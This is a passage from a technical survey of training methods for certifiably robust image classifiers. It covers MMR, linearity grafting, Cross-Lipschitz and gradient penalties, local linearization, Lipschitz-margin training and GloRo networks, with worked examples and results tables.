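Certified training with MMR raised the test error from 7% to about 14% on traffic signs and from 25% to 35% on CIFAR-10. One reason is that the network has to separate all images in the same region with a single linear function. An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how this can cause errors. When they enlarged the regions of their MNIST network without losing accuracy, test images that shared a region always had the same label. Enlarging the regions further lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and some regions then contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as 1 and 7.

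Training with MMR does not always reduce accuracy. On the one-hidden-layer traffic-sign network, a version that Croce and colleagues tuned for accuracy had a test error of 11.2%, against 12.3% for ordinary training. The larger losses of accuracy occurred where they tuned MMR for a low certified error.

### All ℓp norms at once

A network with good certificates for one norm may have none for another. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, trained for ℓ∞ robustness, has a certified error of 4.4% for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1, but 100% for ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.3. Croce and Hein (2019) showed in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* that inside a linear region, certificates for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are enough to give certificates for every ℓp norm between them.

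Let ρ_1 and ρ_∞ be the certified radii for the two norms, each the smaller of d_B and d_D. No region or decision hyperplane cuts into the ℓ1 ball or the ℓ∞ ball, so both balls lie on the same side of every hyperplane. A half-space that contains both also contains their convex hull, the smallest convex set around them. The largest ℓp ball inside the hull has radius

ρ_1 / (ρ_1/ρ_∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

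where α is the fractional part of ρ_1/ρ_∞. The formula applies when neither ball contains the other. If the ratio is a whole number, the ℓ2 radius is simply √(ρ_1ρ_∞). On MNIST, ρ_1 = 1 and ρ_∞ = 0.1 give an ℓ2 radius of 0.316. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the two balls alone, without the rest of the hull, has a radius of only 0.105. The argument needs linearity, since a curved decision boundary could pass through the hull and still miss both balls.

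Croce and Hein therefore train with MMR terms for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together and call the result MMR-Universal. They count an image as certified only if it is safe for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations of fixed sizes, which are 2, 0.1 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the lowest certified error among the ten other training methods.

| Data | Test error, ordinary | Test error, MMR-Universal | Certified error, MMR-Universal | Certified error, best other |
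|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9% | 3.0% | 20.8% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 86.8% |
| Traffic signs | 6.8% | 16.0% | 52.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.3% | 47.0% | 64.6% | 98.0% |

None of the competing certified methods had trained for more than one norm, so the comparison is good evidence that certificates do not carry over between norms, but weaker evidence that using linear regions is the best way to get certificates for several norms at once. The loss of accuracy is also severe, with twice the ordinary error on CIFAR-10. The network was the same small one as before, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons.

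### Stable gradients on larger networks

Many methods explain a prediction through its gradient, but such an explanation is unreliable if the gradient changes abruptly near the input. Lee and colleagues enlarged linear regions to avoid this problem. Their ℓ2 certificate is the same d_B, used here as a radius within which the gradient stays constant. A constant gradient can still be large, so a robustness certificate also needs d_D.

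They found the quotient |z_r|/‖v_r‖_2 hard to optimise and split it into two parts. Their loss, called ROLL, averages

‖v_r‖_2² + C·max(0, 1 − |z_r|)

over the neurons, which keeps every neuron's gradient small and its input at least 1 away from zero. On MNIST it raised the median distance from 0.0006 to 0.0092 at the same accuracy of 98%, and to 0.0297 at 97%. Even the last figure is only a tenth of the ℓ2 radius of 0.3 at which Croce and colleagues tested their MNIST networks.

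Computing the gradient of every neuron takes the most computation. It requires a matrix with one column per pixel for each layer, though Croce and colleagues describe this as a small overhead. Lee and colleagues compute the columns by freezing the ReLUs in their current states, which makes the network linear. Subtracting a neuron's value for an all-zero image from its value for an image with one pixel set to 1 and the rest to 0 then gives the neuron's derivative with respect to that pixel. An image with d pixel values requires d + 1 passes through the frozen network, which can run in parallel. For training, a random sample of pixels gives an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient norms. With three sampled pixels, a training step on MNIST took 3 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 for ordinary training and 312 for backpropagation from every neuron.

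Sampling allowed them to use the method as a training penalty for an 18-layer residual network on 299 × 299 colour photographs from Caltech-256, which has 256 classes. Computing the certificate for images with about 270,000 values took too much computation, so they searched instead for large gradient changes within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/256. The median of the largest change they found fell by only 6%.

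### Linearity grafting

One can also remove a region boundary instead of pushing it away. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions az + b, then trains the slope a and intercept b. In the three-ReLU network, replacing the second ReLU with the function z_2 removes the hyperplane that limited the radius at (0.8, 0.5), and the region certificate there rises from 0.15 to 0.5. But the replacement also changes the classifier, and the margin at (0, 0.8) drops from 1.2 to 0.4.

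Chen and colleagues start from an adversarially trained network and choose neurons that are undecided for many images but have little influence on the output. After further training, they check the result with a complete verifier, which splits undecided neurons into cases. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* instead selects neurons by their effect on the local Lipschitz constant. A neuron's score is the width of its input range times the largest absolute weight connecting it to a selected neuron in the next layer, so selection runs backwards from the last layer. A "slope loss" is also meant to push undecided ReLUs towards always being active or always being inactive, but the formula as printed is smallest for inactive neurons and largest for active ones, so it pushes only towards inactivity.

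The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. Grafting with a slope of at most 1 can increase the true local Lipschitz constant, contrary to one of the paper's lemmas. For example, the function max(0, y) − max(0, y) is always zero, but replacing the first ReLU with 0.5y gives a function with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. The lemma's proof compares the widths of computed output ranges instead of the true constants. The certified accuracies do not depend on the lemma, because they come from the complete verifier.

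For CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2/255, the next table gives ordinary accuracy and then certified robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. Both grafting methods add a loss that discourages undecided ReLUs.

| Network | Adversarial training | 2022 grafting | Lipschitz-aware grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B (small) | 80.1 / 36.7 | 71.9 / 49.0 | 71.1 / 52.0 |
| ConvBig | 86.8 / 1.5 | 77.0 / 41.3 | 69.4 / 50.6 |
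| ConvHuge (17 million parameters) | 89.6 / 0.2 | 75.5 / 25.5 | 68.9 / 51.4 |

The gain is largest on the largest network, where almost nothing could be certified after adversarial training alone, but accuracy there falls by about 21 points. On CIFAR-100, grafting without the slope loss raised certified accuracy from 1.8% to 25.5%. On MNIST, the newer method certified 81.8%, compared with 95.3% for the older one.

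On CNN-B, the reported local constant fell from 66 to 16.6, below the 20.8 of a network trained with interval bounds. The new score's contribution is doubtful, because grafting the neurons with the lowest scores instead of the highest gave a constant of 17.5 and a certified accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 52.0%, a difference of three images.

Grafting also performs worse than the best methods that train directly on certified bounds. On CNN-B, two of these methods certified 57.0% and 58.3% of the images, with an ordinary accuracy of about 71%. They took about 184 minutes to train, while grafting without the slope loss took 39 minutes and certified 51.6%.

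## Penalising gradients at the training points

MMR needs the gradient of every neuron, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 training method needs only the gradients of the class scores. It penalises the slopes of the margins at the training points, which is expected to make the margins flat in the surrounding balls too. This should increase the certified radius, although training never computes it.

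### The Cross-Lipschitz functional

Theorem 2.1 certifies a large radius when the margins are large and their slopes are small. The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, already enlarges the margins. For an input x of class c it equals

log(1 + Σ_{k≠c} e^{f_k(x) − f_c(x)}),

which shrinks as f_c moves ahead of the other scores. To reduce the slopes as well, Hein and Andriushchenko add λ times the Cross-Lipschitz functional

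Ω(f) = (1/n) Σ_i (1/K²) Σ_{l,m} ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂².

The outer sum runs over the n training points and the inner sum over all ordered pairs of the K classes.

Suppose there is one training point and three classes, and the class scores have gradients (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) at that point. The squared distances between the gradients are 5, 4 and 1. Each pair occurs twice in the sum, so Ω = 20/9, or about 2.22.

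Adding the same function h to every score changes neither the cross-Lipschitz constant nor Ω. If h has the gradient (10, 0) at the training point, the three gradients become (12, 0), (10, 1) and (10, 0), but Ω is still 20/9. A penalty on the sum of the gradients' squared norms would rise from 5 to 345. The cross-entropy loss also depends only on differences between scores, so neither part of the training objective restricts h. Hein and Andriushchenko regard this as the main difference from *Parseval Networks*, which keeps the Lipschitz constant of the whole network below one.

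The functional does not require a loop over pairs. Writing g_l for the gradient of score l and expanding the square gives

Σ_{l,m} ‖g_l − g_m‖² = 2K Σ_l ‖g_l‖² − 2‖Σ_l g_l‖².

In the example, the squared norms add up to 5 and the sum of the gradients, (2, 1), also has squared norm 5, so the right-hand side is 30 − 10 = 20. After dividing by K², each training point contributes (2/K) Σ_l ‖g_l − ḡ‖², which is twice the variance of the class gradients g_l around their average ḡ. The penalty therefore needs only K gradients per training point. For ImageNet, this means computing 1,000 gradients instead of a gradient difference for each of 499,500 pairs of classes.

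The formula Hein and Andriushchenko print for networks with one hidden layer is missing the factor K in the first term. It would give 0 in the example, and a negative number if all three classes had the same non-zero gradient.

Even K gradients are too many when there are a thousand classes. *ROAD* (2026), a paper on training image generators, avoids a similar computation with a classical random estimate. One way to make such an estimate is to give each score a random sign, add up the signed scores and backpropagate once through the sum. The squared norm of this gradient equals Σ_l ‖g_l‖² on average. If we first subtracted the mean of the signs from each sign, the average would be Σ_l ‖g_l − ḡ‖², which would give an unbiased estimate of Ω.

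Ω is only a rough substitute for the denominator in Theorem 2.1. The theorem uses the steepest margin between the predicted class and a rival, while Ω averages over all pairs of classes, so a single steep pair has little effect on it. The correct class is involved in a fifth of the pairs when there are ten classes, and in 0.2% when there are 1,000. Most importantly, Ω measures the slope only at the training point, while the denominator depends on the slope throughout a ball.

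### The 2017 experiments

Hein and Andriushchenko compared the penalty with weight decay and dropout on networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, the penalty gave larger certified radii and larger adversarial distances, with similar or lower test error. For one image of the digit 1, their attack needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 2.6 on the penalised network, compared with 1.2 on the network trained with weight decay and 1.1 on the one trained with dropout. They argue that the penalised network's new answer, 8, is reasonable because the altered image lies between a 1 and an 8. But their captions to eight further examples describe the new decision as clearly wrong for all the neural networks.

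On CIFAR-10 with augmented training data, the penalty led to low test error and larger adversarial distances, but did not significantly improve the certified radii. Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that the network was too simple for the task. On German traffic signs, the penalty gave larger adversarial distances than weight decay. Dropout achieved similar distances and a much lower test error, although its certified radii were slightly smaller.

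On the 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, adversarial distances with the gradient penalty were two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, with and without data augmentation, but the test error was slightly higher. Differentiating the scores with respect to the input slowed training tenfold.

This network has no certificates, so the longer distances are weak evidence of robustness. The attack follows the gradients at the original image, and the penalty changes those same gradients. A longer perturbation may mean that the decision boundary has moved away, or only that the gradient has become less accurate at locating it. On the small MNIST networks, the larger certified radii show that at least part of the gain in robustness was real. Croce and colleagues' later verification of such a network also supports this.

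### Replacing the second derivative with a finite difference

Finlay and Oberman penalise one gradient per example, that of the training loss ℓ:

ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q².

For the cross-entropy loss, this gradient is Σ_{k≠c} p_k (∇f_k − ∇f_c), where p_k is the probability that the network assigns to class k. It therefore combines the gradients of the margins used in the certificate, with more weight on classes that have higher probability.

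They derive the squared form from adversarial training. Suppose an attacker maximises the loss but pays a price of ‖v‖²/(2s) for a perturbation v. If the curvature of the loss is at most C and b is the norm of its gradient, a perturbation of length r gains the attacker at most

br + Cr²/2 − r²/(2s).

When sC < 1, the maximum over r is the penalty (λ/2)b², where λ = s/(1 − sC). The derivation treats C as fixed, although C changes during training. It also requires a smooth loss, which the ReLU networks trained by Finlay and Oberman don't have, so it motivates the penalty but doesn't prove a bound for their models.

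Gradient descent on the penalty requires its derivative with respect to the weights. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so an exact calculation differentiates twice. Drucker and LeCun introduced this "double backpropagation" in 1991, but Finlay and Oberman considered it too expensive for large networks. They replace it with three steps:

1. Backpropagate to the input and divide the gradient by its ℓ2 norm to get the direction d.
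2. Keep d fixed and evaluate the loss at x + hd, with h = 0.01.
3. Use [(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h]² in place of ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂², and update the weights with one more ordinary backpropagation.

For the loss ℓ(y) = y² − 1 at y = 0.5, the exact slope is 1, but the quotient in step 3 is 1.01 because of the curvature. Finlay and Oberman argue that the method therefore also reduces the error of the linear approximation, ω, which their ω-bound depends on. But the effect extends only 0.01 from the training point and in only one direction, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2/255 on an ImageNet image can have an ℓ2 norm of 3.0.

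On CIFAR-10 networks, finite differences were about 50% faster than double backpropagation. The next table shows top-5 errors for a ResNet-50 that Finlay and Oberman trained on ImageNet with four graphics cards. A prediction counts as a top-5 error if the correct class is not among the five highest scores. The attacks use ℓ∞ perturbations on 1,000 images.

| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
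|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 90.2% | 98.9% | 20.3 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.7% | 70.6% | 97.5% | 32.6 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 10.3% | 52.8% | 95.9% | 33.9 |

The stronger penalty removed two fifths of the errors at 2/255 but hardly any at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman reported that training took 50% longer, although their own figures give 61% to 67%. They lacked the resources to run standard adversarial training on ImageNet for comparison. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 2/255 did slightly better than the stronger penalty on clean images and at both attack sizes, but took twice as long.

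### Why the global bound was vacuous

Finlay and Oberman also divided each image's margin by an estimate of the global Lipschitz constant. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this did not rule out errors on any image at any perturbation size they tested. One reason is that the steepest gradient anywhere determines the constant. With λ = 1 on ImageNet, the penalty lowered the average ℓ2 gradient norm of the margin-based loss from 1.12 to 0.27, but the largest observed norm was still 2.12.

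Converting the radius from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ reduces it further. For ℓ2 perturbations, the global constant gave the same network an average radius of 0.26, while attacks needed 1.75. On ImageNet, the conversion divides the radius by √150,528, or about 388, which leaves 0.0007, about a sixth of one brightness step and a twelfth of 2/255. Calculating the ℓ∞ radius directly can give a larger value, because the ℓ1 norm of a gradient is often less than 388 times its ℓ2 norm, but the radius would have to be twelve times larger to reach 2/255 for a typical image.

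Randomised smoothing gave better guarantees for a penalised network. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 1, it certified 53% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, compared with 10% for an ordinarily trained network and 60% for one trained with random noise. These guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the network's own predictions.

### Penalising the error of the linear approximation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, address the change in the gradient around a training point directly. They measure the largest error of the linear approximation in the ball of allowed perturbations:

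γ(ε, x) = max_{‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε} |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨δ, ∇ℓ(x)⟩|.

Unlike ω, this quantity belongs to a single input and counts errors in both directions. For every allowed perturbation, the triangle inequality gives

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |⟨δ, ∇ℓ(x)⟩| + γ(ε, x).

The loss can therefore change little if the slope and the error are both small. Qin and colleagues train on

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|⟨δ*, ∇ℓ(x)⟩|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest error. For ℓ(y) = y² − 1 at y = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the error is δ², so γ = 0.01, and the last term is μ · 0.1.

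The idea came from a failure of adversarial training. Developers usually find the perturbed training images with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps and returns to the allowed ball after each one. Fewer steps make training faster, but when Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with one or two steps, the networks had 0% accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255, and γ was around 10. With four or more steps, accuracy was about 46% and γ was around 0.1. The loss surface of the networks trained with one or two steps had become so curved that a short search no longer found the perturbations that fooled them.

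Penalising γ prevented this. With only two search steps per update and μ = 0, a network kept 44.5% accuracy under the strong attack. Qin and colleagues give a partial explanation for why γ works even without the gradient term. The cross-entropy loss is curved as a function of the scores, so it can hardly be both steep and linear in the input. Up to an approximation error, they prove

|⟨δ, ∇ℓ(x)⟩| ≤ √(2γ/p_c),

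where p_c is the probability of the correct class. If p_c = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, the linear part of the change in loss is at most about 0.15. On ImageNet, the explicit gradient term still improved the results.

In 2019 the method set a record on ImageNet, where a ResNet-152 trained with it kept 47.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of size 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. On 128 TPU cores, training took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255 the method offered no advantage, with 6.1% accuracy under attack and much lower clean accuracy than adversarial training.

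The 47.0% accuracy on ImageNet was measured on the first 1,000 test images with a weaker attack than the best available, because trying every target class would have taken days. On a CIFAR-10 network, the stronger attack lowered the method's accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8%, so the ImageNet figure is probably also somewhat too high. The figure is not a certified accuracy either, because a gradient search may miss the true maximum in γ, and then the inequality no longer bounds the loss.

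### Gradient penalties since 2024

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, returned to the simplest penalty, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient at unperturbed training images. They trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet using exact double backpropagation. The table gives top-1 accuracy under AutoAttack for ℓ∞ perturbations. AutoAttack, now the standard test, is a set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

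| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At 1/255 the two robust networks are almost equal, and the gap grows with the size of the perturbation. This is consistent with a penalty that acts only at the training points, although the adversarial training also targeted 4/255 specifically.

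The success of the gradient penalty depended on the activation function. With the same recipe on a ResNet-50, the penalty gave 6.8% accuracy under attack with ReLUs and 30.0% with GELUs, which are smooth. Adversarial training gave 31.6% and 32.6% respectively. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure with ReLUs to the kinks in the function. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps between linear regions, so a small step in the weights can change the penalty in a way that its derivative does not predict. Finlay and Oberman's finite differences worked with ReLUs, but with a weaker penalty and much lower robustness. Their best ImageNet network kept 47% top-5 accuracy at 2/255, while the Swin-B kept 66% top-1 accuracy.

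Adversarial training remains ahead. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.3% for an adversarially trained Swin-L, a larger version of the same architecture. Work on the penalties also continues. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025), for example, compares penalties on four norms of the Jacobian and reports gains for its chosen norm on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

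Local linearity penalties now serve mainly to stabilise fast adversarial training, which uses a single gradient step per update. Such training is prone to "catastrophic overfitting", the same failure that Qin and colleagues observed. In one ImageNet run by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, a network had 52% accuracy against the single-step attack and 10% against PGD with 100 steps. GradAlign, a penalty from 2020, counters this by aligning the gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy. ELLE, a more recent penalty, takes two random perturbations η₁ and η₂ and a random number a between 0 and 1, and penalises

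|a·ℓ(x + η₁) + (1 − a)·ℓ(x + η₂) − ℓ(x + aη₁ + (1 − a)η₂)|².

This is zero wherever the loss is linear and requires no input gradient. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that both penalties improve robustness to larger perturbations but require additional computation.

Newer methods try to avoid that extra computation. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares two gradients that single-step training already computes, one before and one after the attack step. In its CIFAR-10 run, the angle between these gradients began to widen about 50 batches before the accuracies under weak and strong attacks visibly diverged. It then adjusts the size of the attack step instead of adding a penalty, and it matches or exceeds the robustness of earlier fast methods.

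### Small gradients at the data and steep slopes between them

None of these penalties limits the slope between the training points. The following margins are all positive at a training point y = 1:

| Margin | Value at 1 | Slope at 1 | Steepest slope | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(y) | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh(10y) | 1.00 | 0.00000008 | 10 | 1 |
| tanh(20(y − 0.5)) | 1.00 | 0.0000002 | 20 | 0.5 |

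The third margin has a lower cross-entropy loss and a lower gradient penalty at y = 1 than the first, although its boundary is only half as far away. Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty favours classifiers that are flat near the data, but it does not determine how far from the data the steep part begins.

A penalty on the loss gradient can also shrink without any change in the classifier's decisions. For example, with two classes, a margin of 2 and a slope of 5, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has norm 0.6. Multiplying both scores by 5 raises the margin to 10 and the slope to 25, but leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. The norm still falls to 0.001, because the network now assigns almost all the probability to its predicted class. Finlay and Oberman also discuss the opposite case, in which a defence shrinks the gradient and the margin together without improving robustness.

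Both effects are forms of gradient masking, which misleads attacks that follow the gradient. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that Athalye and colleagues found gradient masking in most of the defences they examined, and that AutoAttack was a response. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) cite AutoAttack's results for 49 published defences. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. A method that reduces gradients by design therefore needs stronger evidence of robustness than a failed gradient attack.

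Finlay and Oberman tested their networks with four attacks, including one that does not use gradients. PGD found the closest adversarial image in most cases, which would be unlikely if masking were the main reason for the improvement. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked more thoroughly. Doubling the number of attack steps fooled their network on only 0.02% more of the images. The penalised network kept 64% accuracy against perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, and 54% against a direct PGD attack. If its own gradients had been misleading, the transferred perturbations should have fooled it more often than the direct attack. Masking therefore probably does not explain most of the 51.6%, but that figure is still an upper estimate of the true robust accuracy.

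Their measurements also show that gradients can be much larger near a data point than at the point itself. The penalised and the adversarially trained network had similar gradient norms at the original images. Along the path to an attacked image, the norm rose strongly in both networks, and more so in the penalised one. Applying the penalty at adversarially perturbed images instead gave 56.5% accuracy at 4/255, slightly above adversarial training. However, that network had started from an adversarially trained one, so most of its robustness did not come from the penalty.

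A small gradient certifies robustness only when combined with a proved bound on the error of the linear approximation, such as the one given by Singla and Feizi's curvature bounds. Certifying a test image also requires the gradient at that image, but the penalty was applied only at the training points.

Sampling more points around the training data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Khan and colleagues prove that if a classifier tolerates changes of size ε in a network's internal features, and the network is L-Lipschitz around the input, then the whole model tolerates input perturbations of size ε/L. In training, they add Gaussian noise to the data and penalise the network wherever it stretches a distance by more than a factor of L. On MNIST, their best model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ size of 0.2, where all the unconstrained models essentially collapsed. Some violations of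 the constraint remained after training, so they call the robustness "empirical rather than certified". ε/L would be a certified radius if the Lipschitz bound were proved instead of sampled.

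## Training losses built from the certified margin

Gradient penalties limit a classifier's slope at the training points but not between them. A loss can instead include an upper bound on the slope, so that training optimizes the certificate directly. This bound must be recomputed at every training step, and most of the accurate methods for local Lipschitz constants are too slow for that. Most of these losses therefore use the product of the layer norms, a global bound that Hein and Andriushchenko had dismissed as too coarse.

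### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, train the network as if every perturbation did the greatest possible damage. Let L be a bound on the global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores, c the correct class, and ε the perturbation size to be certified. They add √2·L·ε to every score except that of the correct class and then compute the usual cross-entropy loss:

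log(1 + Σ_{i≠c} e^{f_i(x) + √2·L·ε − f_c(x)}).

The factor √2 comes from the most a perturbation can reduce the correct class's lead over a rival. A perturbation of size ε moves the score vector by at most Lε, so if the correct score falls by a and the rival's rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ (Lε)². The lead shrinks by a + b, which reaches its maximum of √2·Lε when a = b. If the correct class still leads after √2·Lε is added to the other scores, no perturbation of size ε can change the decision. Brau and colleagues give the factor for other norms as 2^(1/q), which is 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1.

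A tighter version replaces √2·L with L_sub·‖w_c − w_i‖, where L_sub bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network before its last layer and w_i is the last layer's weight vector for class i. This product is a global bound on the cross-Lipschitz constant, and Tsuzuku and colleagues use it for their certificates.

The layer norms come from power iteration, which applies a layer to a vector of length 1, applies the transposed layer to the result, rescales that to length 1 and repeats. The length of the layer's output approaches the spectral norm. The weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough if it starts from the previous step's vector. This takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

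Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates it and would make the radius too large. This is harmless during training, but the final certificate requires an upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that a corrected estimate is an upper bound with probability of only about 20% for one random starting vector, but taking the largest result from 128 starting vectors reduces the chance of failure to less than one in a trillion.

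On an MNIST network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02. An attack on the ordinary network needed a median perturbation of 0.97. The results were weaker on a 16-layer residual network for photographs of house numbers, where the median certified radius was 0.029 and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. Under an attack of ℓ2 size 0.5, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 21% for a network trained with weight decay.

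Parseval networks and a penalty on spectral norms did no better than weight decay in that test. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to the fact that neither method enlarges the margins and both ignore batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output and can undo the limit on the weights. Their own bound includes the rescaling.

### A class for uncertified inputs

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, leave the existing scores alone and add another. Their GloRo networks have an extra class, ⊥, which means "not certified". If j is the predicted class and K_ij bounds the Lipschitz constant of f_j − f_i, the extra score is

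f_⊥(x) = max_{i≠j} { f_i(x) + ε·K_ij }.

When f_j(x) is larger than f_⊥(x), every margin is larger than the amount a perturbation of size ε could remove, so the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network outputs ⊥. No training image has the label ⊥, so ordinary cross-entropy training pushes f_⊥ below the score of the correct class.

The earlier picture, with scores of 7 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for ship, illustrates both losses. Let ε = 1 and K_ij = √2·L for every pair.

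| L | Added to rivals | Certified radius | Ordinary loss | Lipschitz-margin loss | GloRo loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 1.20 | 1.23 |

The ordinary loss depends only on the scores, so it is the same in every row. The other two losses increase with L. In the last row, dog reaches 7.83 and exceeds cat, so the picture is not certified at ε = 1 and the GloRo network outputs ⊥.

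Multiplying all the scores by 5 also multiplies L by 5, so the radius stays the same. The ordinary loss drops almost to zero, but the Lipschitz-margin loss in the last row rises from 1.20 to 4.16, because that image is uncertified. Rescaling can still lower the Lipschitz-margin loss on a certified image without making the network more robust. In the row with L = 1, it falls from 0.45 to 0.05.

The two losses differ more when there are many classes. Suppose the correct class has a score of 7, 999 rivals each have a score of 1, and L = 2. Every rival is more than twice the required distance away, but the addition to the rivals' scores still raises the Lipschitz-margin loss from 1.25 to 3.76, because the loss sums 999 small terms. The GloRo loss is only 1.26, because only one rival enters f_⊥. Leino and colleagues describe this as avoiding a penalty for distant boundaries.

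Because the loss takes the maximum over competing classes, each update addresses only one of them. If several are almost equally close, another may take its place at the next step. *Efficient Margin Maximization* (EMMA), the loss that *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced for GloRo networks, addresses this limitation by handling possible adversarial examples from all classes at once.

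Leino and colleagues obtained their best results with a loss that has separate terms for accuracy and robustness. The accuracy term is the cross-entropy of the original scores, and the robustness term penalises how much adding ⊥ changes the predicted probabilities. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by CRA. BCP is a training method from 2020 that combines a global Lipschitz bound with an interval for each neuron.

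| Data and ℓ2 radius | GloRo | BCP | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0 / 62.8 | 92.4 / 47.9 | 88.1 / 44.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | 77.0 / 58.4 | 65.7 / 51.3 | 60.1 / 50.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 0.14 | 35.5 / 22.4 | 28.8 / 20.1 | out of memory |

Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took less than half a second, because the global bound is computed once and each image then needs only an ordinary evaluation of the network. BCP took 6 seconds and Wong and Kolter's method 42 minutes. Randomised smoothing certified more images (64.2%), but its guarantees hold only with high probability, and it took over ten hours.

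The comparison changes the activation function as well as the loss. The GloRo networks in the table use MinMax, which outputs the larger and smaller values of each pair of neurons, while the other two methods use ReLUs. Leino and colleagues state that GloRo matches or beats both competitors even with ReLUs, but later figures do not support this. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists GloRo networks with ReLUs at 50.1% on MNIST, 49.3% on CIFAR-10 and 13.2% on TinyImageNet. BCP scores higher on the last two, although the TinyImageNet comparison is uneven because the GloRo network has fewer layers.

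### Local bounds during training

Huang and colleagues found a local bound that is fast enough to use in training. It relies on the fact that a neuron whose output is constant over the ball cannot pass on any change. The calculation has four steps:

1. Bound the input of every neuron over the ball, using interval arithmetic.
2. Mark a ReLU as constant if its input is never positive.
3. Delete the row of weights that feeds each constant neuron and the column of the next matrix that reads its output.
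4. Recompute the spectral norms of the reduced matrices and multiply them.

Deleting a row or column never increases a spectral norm, so the result is never larger than the global product. How much smaller it is depends on which rows are deleted, and a deletion helps only if it removes part of the direction the matrix stretches most.

This method treats an always-active ReLU as varying, although other local methods make use of its known slope. Huang and colleagues considered treating such neurons as linear and merging the matrices on either side. They would then have had to add the remaining terms using the triangle inequality, and the sum could exceed the global bound.

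To make more neurons constant, they cap each ReLU at a learned threshold θ. A neuron whose input stays above θ then always outputs θ. Their example is a network with three inputs, two hidden layers with the weight matrix diag(3, 2, 1), and an output that sums the three values from the last hidden layer. All thresholds are 1, the input is (1, −1, 0), and the ball has radius 0.1.

| First-layer neuron | Range of its input | Output |
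|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | constant, 1 |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | constant, 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | between 0 and 0.1 |

The same two neurons are constant in the second layer. Only the third neuron's weights of 1 remain, so the local bound is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. The global product is 3 · 3 · √3, or about 15.6. Most of the improvement comes from the cap, because with ordinary ReLUs the first neuron would remain in both layers and the bound would be 3 · 3 · √2, or about 12.7.

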